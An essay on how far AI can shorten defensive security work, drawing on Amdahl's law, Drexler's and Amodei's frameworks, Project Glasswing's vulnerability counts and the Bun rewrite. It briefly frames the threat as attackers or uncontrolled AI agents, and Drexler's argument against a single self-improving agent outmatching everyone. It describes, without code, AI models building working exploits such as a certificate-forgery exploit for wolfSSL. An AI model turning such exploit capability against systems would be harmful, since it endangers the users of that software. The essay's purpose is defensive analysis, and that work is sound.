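# Which parts of a defensive buildout AI can speed up, and which it cannot

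## What a defensive buildout is and what sets its length

A defensive buildout is the work of making a society's systems safe against a coming class of attackers. It begins with the search for weaknesses in software, equipment and public health, and ends only when protections are in place, such as when the corrected program is running on a hospital's computers or the vaccine is in people's arms. The attackers may be people who use advanced AI, or AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) that nobody controls. Defenders can also use AI, which already does some of their work much faster than people can. These gains don't determine how much sooner the whole programme finishes, because AI barely speeds up a good part of the work.

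### Drexler's proposal

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an influential version of the idea. Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task. He disputed a picture then common in writing about AI risk, in which a single agent improves itself until it outmatches everyone, and people face it without comparable tools. A translation service, to take one of his examples, might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry and history but only turn one text into another. Designing a secure computer system is also a bounded task, and so is designing a new AI service. On this view, very capable services "will (or readily could)" exist before very capable general agents do, and people could spend the interval preparing.

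Drexler divides the preparation into four parts. First, AI systems compete in design exercises, with one side inventing attacks and the other inventing defences. He would bias the simulated conditions towards the attackers and give the defence far larger resources, so that a defence that passes has a wide margin. Defenders then deploy the resulting systems in advance. The other two parts continue indefinitely. Defenders monitor the physical capabilities that untrustworthy actors could turn into a threat, and they use physical measures to stop them. A superintelligent agent that appeared in such a world would have no special power. Here Drexler draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that an agent holds a strategic "superpower" only while everybody else lacks it.

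The argument assumes that defenders can prepare unopposed, which is the easiest part to doubt. Drexler accepts that services able to build almost anything could also build dangerous agents or help malicious people, so the advance that lets defenders start work also brings attacks closer. Agents already exist, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes some that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. These resemble the task-focused agents that Drexler counted among the services more than the self-improving agent he was arguing against, so they do not refute him, but they make a long period of unopposed preparation harder to assume. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several discussions of the model with Drexler, treats the ideas as important but is sceptical about many of the conclusions.

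How long the preparation would take is also open. Drexler presents it as an abstract sketch and sets aside how people's interests and choices would shape the path. He expects people to keep making the strategic decisions, choosing among excellent options, "deliberated at a human pace". Under pressure, a decision maker could scan the options and choose quickly. In biomedical research, he regards human oversight as part of the task. Deliberation and oversight are sensible things to want, but they add human time to a schedule that has a deadline.

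### The head start

The deadline for a defensive buildout is set by the head start, which is the time between defenders first having a capability and attackers or uncontrolled agents having a comparable one. Suppose a developer gives a group of defenders a model that finds software flaws no earlier tool could find, and nine months later anyone can download a model as good. The head start is nine months, so a buildout that takes seven months finishes two months early, while one that takes fifteen leaves six months in which attackers can use the new capability against systems that still lack protection.

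Real programmes finish piece by piece, so the danger varies over those six months, and defenders gain by securing the most important systems first. A government can also order equipment or open negotiations years before the new capability arrives, and whatever it completes by then takes no time from the head start. Forecasters can only estimate how long the head start will be, but the length of the buildout is easier to study because past programmes have recorded dates.

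### What a speed-up is worth

When steps must follow one another, the new total is the sum of each step's original time divided by its speed-up:

new total = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃/s₃ + …

Here t is the time a step used to take and s is the factor by which it has sped up, with s = 1 for an unchanged step. If a job takes twelve months and AI does half of it ten times faster, that half shrinks to 0.6 months, the other half still takes 6, and the total is 6.6. Speeding up the first half a hundredfold gives a total of 6.06 months, and an unlimited speed-up gives 6. A residual bottleneck is a step that still takes about as long after AI has sped up the work around it. In this example it is the unchanged half, which goes from 50% of the schedule to 91% in the tenfold case.

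Engineers know this reasoning as Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, was arguing against the hope that many processors working side by side would make computers vastly faster. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production work went on managing data, that this housekeeping seemed to be sequential, and that designers of special-purpose machines might halve it but could hardly cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore hold the gain to between five and seven times. His paper contained no equations. In the form that later writers gave it, if a fraction f of the original time becomes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

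1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

and however large s becomes, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − f). Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function: make that function infinitely fast and the program runs at most four times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same formula to AI in hardware design. If producing a candidate design takes 20% of the time, doing it twenty times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.235. The 20% there is an assumption chosen for illustration, and nobody should read it as a measurement.

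The same sum works for a longer chain. The invented figures below are for a serious flaw in widely used software and its patch (the software change that removes the flaw).

| Step | Weeks before | Speed-up | Weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 16 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Write the patch | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Review the patch | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Test it in use | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Install it everywhere | 16 | 1 | 16 |
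| Whole job | 52 | 1.9 | 27.6 |

Doubling the speed of the first two steps again would save less than a week, while cutting installation time by a quarter would save four weeks.

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, but people often respond to a faster tool by taking on more work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models AI-assisted work, treating human judgement on new problems as the part that cannot run in parallel. It presents Gustafson's law as an alternative to Amdahl's, in which the extra capacity is used to handle more routine problems in the same time. This can help defenders, since a team that audits a hundred programs in a year instead of ten makes more systems safer. But if safety requires one particular job to finish before the head start runs out, Amdahl's law applies.

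### Parallel work and queues

Most large programmes do several things at once, so adding up the time each step takes overstates their length. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest possible duration of the project. For example, a waterworks might need new control software and a new pump. The software takes ten weeks to write and test. The pump takes thirty weeks to arrive, and fitting it and connecting the software takes another two. The project takes thirty-two weeks even if AI writes and tests the software in a day, because the software is not on the critical path. If the supplier instead delivers the pump in six weeks, the software becomes the longer branch, and using AI to finish it sooner shortens the project.

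Managers can also shorten a critical path by overlapping its steps. *Between Spark and Silicon* gives the example of checking part of a design while the rest is still being produced. The amount of work stays the same, but the project finishes earlier. The gain depends on having people free at the right moment, which a diagram of the steps does not show.

Another distinction is between how long one item takes and throughput, the number of items a step completes in a given time. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated chemistry workflow that handled 16 samples in parallel and ran 688 experiments in 8 days. The paper counts this as a speed-up of about 40 times, based on an estimated half a day for each experiment by hand. If all 16 places stayed full around the clock, each experiment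 took about four and a half hours, roughly half a working day. Nearly all of the gain came from running many experiments in parallel and through the night. Someone who needed the result of one experiment before designing the next would have gained very little.

When AI speeds up one stage of the work but not the next, a queue forms between them. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 flaws to find and check. Its analysts find 20 a week and its reviewers can check 25 a week, so the work takes about 50 weeks. If AI finds all 1,000 in the first week, the reviewers still need 40 weeks to check them, so finding flaws fifty times faster shortens the whole job by only about a fifth. If AI finds 5,000 flaws instead, the last one waits almost four years to be checked, even though the reviewers work as fast as before.

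Software firms already describe this effect. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it thinks this figure overstates the gain in productivity. It warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as AI writes it. In Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software, it says the limit has already moved from finding flaws to patching them. *The Final Bottleneck*, a developer's essay of February 2026, describes how some projects cope by restricting incoming changes. One of them, Pi, automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted people. This protects the reviewers, but it leaves real flaws unfixed if the rejected changes include repairs for them.

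### Five kinds of step

The arithmetic needs a value of s for every step. The requirements for finishing a step are a better guide to that value than AI's general ability, which does not give a value for each step. The steps of a buildout fall into five kinds according to these requirements.

1. Work a machine can check. A school timetable is an everyday case: a computer can confirm in an instant that no teacher is due in two rooms at once. An AI system can try thousands of answers and keep the one that passes, so these steps should shrink the most.
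2. Judgement for which a person must answer. An engineer signs a form to say that a bridge is safe to reopen. AI can gather the evidence and draft the form, but the step ends with the sign-off, and a careful engineer will want time to read.
3. Physical work. Somebody has to take out the old boiler and fit the new one. Better planning prevents wasted visits, and beyond that the pace depends on workers, machines and parts.
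4. Deliberate waiting, as in a medical trial. A nurse asks a patient to sit for fifteen minutes after an injection in case of a reaction. The time itself produces the information, and cleverness cannot reveal a reaction that has not happened yet.
5. Agreement between parties. The owners of flats in one building must settle who pays for the new roof. AI can write the proposal in a minute, and the owner on the ground floor can still refuse.

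This sorting is a hypothesis that real programmes can test. If it is right, AI should have shortened the first kind of step by large factors and left the other four mostly unchanged, apart from their paperwork. A physical or diplomatic step that AI shortened tenfold would count against it, as would machine-checkable work that stayed slow for reasons inherent to it.

The closest existing study partly supports the hypothesis. Hebenstreit and colleagues divided biomedical research into nine tasks, eight of them mainly cognitive and one, running the experiments, physical. From a review of published results, they estimated that current AI could roughly double the speed of research, and that future systems might speed up cognitive tasks by up to 100 times and physical ones by up to 25 times. Even in their most advanced scenario, people keep the final sign-off on ethics approval and permits. One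 protein-engineering project that normally took six to twelve months still took six with AI and automated testing, including shipping delays, though the project team thought better planning could cut that to two. The upper figures are projections, and the panel the researchers consulted had only eight members, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments. All eight named scientists' slow adoption of new tools as a critical bottleneck. The estimate of 25 times for physical work still challenges the hypothesis, at least where robots can do the lab work.

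At such speeds, even a small share of work that isn't accelerated greatly limits the overall speed-up. If research time were split evenly between cognitive and physical tasks, making the cognitive tasks 100 times faster and the physical tasks 25 times faster would make the research 40 times faster overall. If 5% of the original time could not be shortened, perhaps because of permits, the overall speed-up would be less than 14 times.

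The boundaries between the kinds can also move. *The Final Bottleneck* maintains that code review, which looks like judgement, "cannot really be automated". But when Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on its own past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the tool would have missed the other bugs. Even so, a machine can now do part of what reviewers did by judgement, and better tests or mathematical proofs could let it do more.

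### Amodei's list of limits

This sorting resembles one in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on the benefits of AI by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. Amodei borrowed a way of thinking from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He suggested asking similarly about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and which other ingredient runs short when intelligence is plentiful. He listed five factors.

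The first limit is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and hardware runs at their own pace. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories and too few measurements to choose among them. The third is intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. The fourth is constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. The fifth is physical laws, such as the speed of light, which are absolute.

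The two lists overlap but don't match one to one. A vaccine trial is a single step of deliberate waiting, but four of Amodei's factors contribute to it: the immune system takes weeks to respond, nobody has the safety data yet, the body is too complex for anyone to predict the result, and the law requires the trial. His "constraints from humans" covers both sign-off and agreement between parties, which affect a schedule differently because one official can sign the same day, while twenty governments have to find a text they all accept. Sorting by step lets planners add up a timetable. Amodei's factors are more useful for judging whether a delay could ever be removed, because a legislature can change a legal requirement but not the speed of an immune response.

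Amodei also expects the limits to loosen over the five to ten years after very powerful AI arrives. He expects the other factors to constrain intelligence heavily at first, and AI to be used increasingly to get around them, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment. A head start of months would fall at the beginning of that period, when the constraints are tightest, and a new method helps only if defenders can develop it, test it and get it accepted before the head start ends. Rules and procedures may be an exception, since a government that is frightened enough can rewrite them in days.

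## Finding and fixing flaws in shared software: Project Glasswing

Shared software is a good test of which steps AI can speed up, because one programme has published a count for nearly every stage of the work. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws, for defensive work on their own code and on open-source code. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The programme is meant to make use of the time before other developers have equally capable models. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, says that Anthropic expected many developers to have such models soon, and that nobody, Anthropic included, had safeguards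 strong enough to prevent their misuse.

### How a flaw moves from discovery to advisory

The model needs little human help to find flaws. It starts from a short instruction, reads the program, guesses where the code might break, and tests each guess. It can then return a report with a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw as a candidate.

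People take over at triage. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic's own staff, reproduces the flaw and rates its severity again. If the flaw is real, they check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers. Anthropic takes care with these reports because maintainers were already receiving many poor ones written by AI. Some maintainers ask to see everything at once, and Anthropic sends them candidates that nobody has checked.

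Under coordinated disclosure, maintainers then had 90 days to release a patch before Anthropic published the details. If they released one sooner, Anthropic waited about 45 days after the patch to give users time to install it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) applies these principles to flaws the company finds in open-source code and in closed code it has permission to test. Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, a public notice of the flaw. Many flaws also receive a CVE number, which identifies them in the international catalogue of known flaws, or an identifier from GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects.

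Mythos Preview built an exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs in billions of devices. The exploit let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine. The maintainers patched the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-5194.

Few candidates had reached that stage by 22 May. The table gives Anthropic's figures for open-source code. Some of the figures for all severities come from a public dashboard that Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list.

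| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High or critical | All severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate found by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | not given |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | not given |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 |
| Given an advisory or identifier | 65 | 88 |

The first three figures for high or critical flaws use the model's own severity ratings, which were often too high. People assessed 1,752 of the candidates and found that 90.6% were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) kept a high or critical rating.

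Anthropic gave three reasons why it had counted patches for only 75 of the 530 serious flaws. Much of the 90-day window remained, so it expected many more patches soon. It was probably missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, which leaves Anthropic to look for the change in the code. The maintainers also had too much work. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

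High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. This may understate the usual time, since only quick repairs could have finished so early in the programme. The figure still suggests that for many reports, the wait for a maintainer to start work is longer than the repair itself.

### The count in November

According to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, 1,862 of them after outside review and 3,225 directly. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws. Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding it has reported or plans to report, had only 217 findings marked "fixed".

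On the dashboard's count, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November. Enough time had also passed to test Anthropic's point about the 90-day window. The 1,596 reports sent by 22 May had all reached their deadlines by 20 August, but most still had no recorded patch in November. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those reports, which is very unlikely, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of the flaws. Patches that Anthropic missed would raise the figure, and some of the reports may have been wrong.

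The queue before triage also grew. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic said on 8 October that it had more than 29,000 candidates and that people had reviewed about 6,000. Based on those rounded figures, its models added almost 9,000 candidates in the next three and a half weeks, while reviewers got through a few hundred. There was another queue between triage and reporting. The firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says that many are real bugs it has not had the capacity to report.

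### Which fixes each count covers

The ledger and the dashboard differ over which flaws maintainers have fixed, with 217 marked fixed in the ledger and 629 in the dashboard, but their totals for reported flaws are almost the same. Infosecurity Magazine breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries: 4,866 reported but not marked fixed, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, only four fewer than the dashboard's total of reports, so the two records cover practically the same flaws in the same open-source projects.

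The dashboard's figure includes any patch that landed after Anthropic sent its report, whether or not the maintainer replied or published an advisory. The ledger keeps a flaw's project and identifier secret until the disclosure window closes, so it may lag behind in showing fixes. The definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) neither confirm nor rule out this guess. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, had found a similar gap in September, when the dashboard gave 421 patches and the ledger 202 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). He suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and checked it too little.

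Garrity also keeps his own count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published that year. He collects them from CVE records, GitHub advisories, Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's ledger, and reads advisories by hand to find others. His list can include flaws missing from the ledger, but it leaves out silent repairs, which have no CVE number. It counts published flaws, so it does not directly measure fixes.

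In late November, Amodei wrote in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a passage that Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) separates this figure from the open-source tally, which it still gives as 629, the figure from 2 November. Because the 18,000 fixes were to Anthropic's own systems, they are not evidence of how quickly volunteers can repair a shared library.

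Other companies have also reported fixes to their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Palo Alto Networks, one of Glasswing's launch partners, put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Companies using Claude Security, a tool for scanning their own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable public model.

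| Count | Code covered | What the number records |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | Open-source projects that received Anthropic's reports | Findings marked fixed in the ledger |
| 629 | The same projects | Patches that Anthropic knows of, announced or not |
| 442 | Any software with a flaw credited to Anthropic | CVEs traced by VulnCheck |
| 271 | Firefox 150 | Flaws Mozilla found and fixed |
| Over 2,100 | The code of companies using Claude Security | Flaws patched in the first three weeks |
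| Over 18,000 | Anthropic's internal systems | Security issues found and fixed |

These figures cannot meaningfully be added together, because some overlap and they cover different events. The best available figure for how fast a defensive buildout can repair shared code is 629, with 217 as a cautious alternative. Neither accounts for the time users take to install a patch after its release.

Some headline figures count only the flaws found. Participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), an article on the model's release to American public bodies. Anthropic did not publish how severe these flaws were or how many the participants had repaired.

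### Disputes over the quality of the findings

A low number of fixes might not matter much if many of the findings are wrong or trivial. Garrity makes several objections of this kind, some stronger than others.

His most striking comparison covers 8 September to 2 November, when Anthropic added 11,813 findings but the ledger gained only 15 fixes. He calls the numbers damning. However, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over roughly the same period, so the ledger probably understates the pace of patching. Even 208 patches are few compared with nearly 12,000 new candidates.

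He also asks how the share of findings that reviewers confirm could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic's definitions mostly explain this. A finding counts as a true positive if the fault is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how much new and useful work a maintainer receives. The ledger counts a finding as a "duplicate" if it is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase in duplicates is not evidence for Garrity's explanation that other people find flaws while they wait in Anthropic's queue.

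Better evidence for that risk comes from flaws that others had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In September, Garrity found 18 in the ledger that maintainers had already patched. VulnCheck had earlier pointed to one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. If defenders keep finding the same bugs as one another, attackers with similar tools can presumably find them too, which makes a long wait in the triage queue more dangerous.

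The dispute over severity matters because people use severity ratings to decide which flaws to deal with first. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms were much closer to Claude, and by November had given the same rating as Claude to 88% of 1,868 findings. A reviewer who confirms that a crash is real may not know how people use the program, what it is meant to protect or which parts an attacker can reach, but its maintainers do.

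curl provides the sharpest test. It is an open-source tool for transferring data, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said on 6 November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. So he had accepted six of the 25 on which he had reached a decision. An earlier batch of five had also yielded a single vulnerability, along with three false positives and an ordinary bug.

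Anthropic's own test gave almost the opposite result. Professional testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met the company's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. The difference may be partly due to who judged the findings, since maintainers apply their own project's definition of a vulnerability. curl is also a single project and may be unusual. Until more maintainers publish their verdicts, nobody can say what share of the unchecked reports deserves a fix, but the confirmed rate of 94.2% is a poor guide.

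Finally, Garrity points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic oversold the danger. The number would also be low if defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. The count alone cannot show which explanation is right, but a comparison with firms that lacked the model comes closer.

### Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access

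Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used Glasswing's restricted launch as a natural experiment. He followed the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them mainly with Chinese technology firms such as Huawei and Lenovo, which never had the model because Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China or Russia. A general rise in published flaws should have appeared in both groups, so Mosk looked at how much more the number rose in the group with access.

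The number of flaws disclosed by participating firms more than doubled relative to the excluded firms, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. The participating firms took no longer than before to fix the flaws reported to them, which is the best evidence so far that finding flaws faster need not slow the rest of the process.

Mosk also found that, before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change while disclosures more than doubled, which by itself cuts the share by more than half. The finding is good evidence that publishing the extra flaws did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that the firms suffered fewer attacks.

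The comparison has limits, several of which Mosk names. Anthropic chose the participants, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. The Chinese firms also had other AI tools, so the study measures the advantage of Mythos Preview over those tools rather than the effect of AI in general. Large non-Chinese firms are a second comparison group, but only until the end of May, because Anthropic gave the model to about 150 more organisations in June.

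Mosk's data also include only the flaws that firms disclose. A company that finds a flaw in its own product may keep quiet until it has a patch, and a flaw that nobody has fixed or published does not appear in the data. Many such flaws could exist. An extra 36 disclosures a month from each of 13 firms comes to about 470, whereas Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. The two groups differ, and partners may have repaired many of these flaws without a public record, particularly in online services they run on their own machines. Mosk's result therefore rules out a visible slowdown in fixing, but a backlog inside the firms could still have grown.

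### Why large vendors and volunteer projects differ

Mosk's firms repair flaws under very different conditions from open-source projects, so the fact that they kept up their pace does not necessarily contradict the open-source figures.

A company that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it directly. Its engineers already know the program, and they don't have to write a report to persuade someone outside the company. Managers can postpone other work, hire reviewers or run tests overnight. Anthropic similarly attributes the speed of repairs through Claude Security to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually need volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure. Microsoft's monthly updates show roughly how many fixes a large vendor can release. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026) puts them at about 570 fixes in July, 620 in August and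 972 in September, each a record at the time. These counts include flaws found by any method, but the September update alone contained more fixes than Anthropic had recorded across 680 open-source projects by November.

Volunteers have fewer ways to respond to a surge in reports because they cannot hire colleagues, and Anthropic is only one of the senders. The Atlantic Council cites curl's lead developer as saying that the rate of security reports had doubled in a year. Glasswing may also have added to the load indirectly. Mosk found that once the participating firms had the model, outside researchers who had previously searched only those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and roughly 2.5 times as many as before in other companies' software. If some of that effort shifts to volunteer projects, they will receive still more reports.

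Staffing probably matters more than whether the code is open. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla employs engineers to maintain it and fixed 271 flaws for a single version.

Organizations with paid staff also face this bottleneck. Booz Allen, a consulting firm, reported that one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. But people who know the systems still have to confirm the flaws and approve the repairs, and according to unwire.hk, Anthropic advises heads of IT to set aside more staff for both. A company can do so by moving people from other projects, an option that a software library with two volunteer maintainers doesn't have.

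### How the backlog grows

A simple queue model makes the difference exact. If valid findings arrive at a rate of a per day and maintainers fix f per day, then after T days

backlog = starting backlog + (a − f) × T

The backlog grows whenever flaws are found faster than they are fixed, however good the tools for either task. Finding flaws faster adds to the backlog more quickly. Fixing them faster requires more repair work or less work per repair.

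The dashboard gives rough values. In the 164 days from 22 May to 2 November, the number of reports rose from 1,596 to 5,087, or about 21 per day, while patches rose from 97 to 629, or about 3 per day. Reported flaws without a patch therefore increased from 1,499 to 4,458, or about 18 per day. Not every report is valid, so a must be lower than 21 per day. But if only 24% of reports were valid, the proportion at curl, about 5 valid findings would still arrive each day, compared with 3 patches, and the backlog would grow. Maintainers would also be spending most of their triage time on invalid reports.

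The clearing time is the number of open findings divided by the number fixed per day. It estimates how long maintainers would need to finish the reports they have if Anthropic sent no more. The period from the launch to 2 November was 209 days.

| | Low count (ledger) | High count (dashboard) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes recorded | 217 | 629 |
| Fixes per day | 1.04 | 3.01 |
| Reports still open | 4,870 | 4,458 |
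| Clearing time | 4,690 days, nearly 13 years | 1,481 days, about 4 years |

Both estimates are far too long for any head start measured in months. To clear the open reports in nine months, maintainers would have to fix about 16 a day, more than five times the higher rate. This calculation excludes candidates that nobody has yet checked or reported.

The estimate also overstates the clearing time in one respect, because maintainers can close an invalid report without writing a patch. If three quarters of the reports were invalid, clearing them all at the higher rate would take about one year. Maintainers also do not have to work through the list in order. Fixing a certificate flaw in a library that runs on billions of devices removes far more danger than fixing a crash in a rarely used file format, so the first few hundred patches could deliver much of the benefit if they are chosen well.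 Choosing them well depends on severity ratings that maintainers trust, and reviewers and maintainers now disagree about those ratings.

### Attempts to widen the human step

Anthropic has responded mainly by letting some reports skip its own reviewers. By October it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The OSS Scanner, which it launched on 8 October, makes this a regular service. Maintainers who sign up get a free scan of their project, and later scans look for new flaws and old ones that earlier scans missed. Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and includes a proposed fix if there is one. Maintainers can specify which inputs are untrusted and how to rate severity, which might reduce disagreements like those at curl.

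This removes a queue at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to check the reports. Whether that is a net gain depends on how long each report takes to check. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation found Anthropic's unreviewed reports as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He said a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can run it and see the result at once. A machine can then check part of what triage previously left to judgement. However, an exploit does not prove that the flaw matters to the project, and a proposed patch still needs a reviewer, as AI-written code does everywhere.

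Bulk reporting can also waste maintainers' time. The November dashboard showed fewer direct reports than the October one because, Anthropic explained, many of the reports it had sent duplicated its other findings. Maintainers had presumably spent time on some of them. Anthropic now aims the scanner at teams that already keep up with their serious reports and have time for more. That is sensible, but it leaves out the projects with the worst shortage of people. Money could help those projects more directly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. The company has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process bug reports.

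The other change is shorter deadlines. For flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days to fix those of high or critical severity and 45 days to fix the rest, instead of 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45, and will try to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't responded after 15 days instead of 30. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It will apply the same deadline to every flaw, reasoning that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find one.

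The argument for publishing flaws sooner is that secrecy protects users only until someone else finds the flaw, and Anthropic now thinks that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. A deadline may also lead a company to prioritize a repair, but it does not add maintainers. If a volunteer project cannot finish a patch in 30 days, publication describes an unpatched flaw to attackers, and users benefit only if they can protect themselves in some other way, such as by switching off the affected feature. Whether earlier publication helps users overall therefore depends on how often attackers independently find these flaws within 90 days, which none of the published counts measures.

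Anthropic will agree on separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. In November it gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline. The new, shorter deadlines will not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including those from the OSS Scanner. Of the reports sent by 2 November, 63% had gone directly to maintainers without human review, so if the mix stays the same, the shorter deadlines will cover little more than a third of future reports.

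## Rewriting code and proving it correct: Bun and seL4

The maintainers in Project Glasswing repair flaws one at a time, but developers can also remove many at once. They can rewrite a program in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which rules out most memory errors, or prove that the program does what an exact description requires. Both used to take too much labour for all but a few programs. A machine can check much of this work, so AI should shorten it a great deal if the hypothesis about kinds of step is right.

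### How Sumner moved Bun to Rust

Bun is a tool for running and packaging programs in JavaScript, the main language of websites. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic built its coding assistant, Claude Code, on it. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to free memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so kept causing memory leaks and crashes, some because the program used memory it had already freed. Attackers can sometimes exploit such errors. Bun's developers already tested for such errors on every change and fed the program random inputs continuously, but new ones kept appearing.

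In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes replacing 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May while supervising about 50 automated workflows that ran Claude. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, with no new features or security fixes in the meantime. His account is not independent, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

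Sumner chose a close translation over a redesign. Each of the 1,448 Zig files became a Rust file with much the same structure, so that engineers who knew the old code could follow the new code. He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. A workflow then recorded how long each piece of memory in every data structure should last, because Rust requires that information and it was not explicit in the Zig code. He tried the method on three files before starting on the rest.

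At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Some new code compiled and looked plausible, but one reviewer noticed that it would free a block of memory while a library was still using it, and that the library would then free it again.

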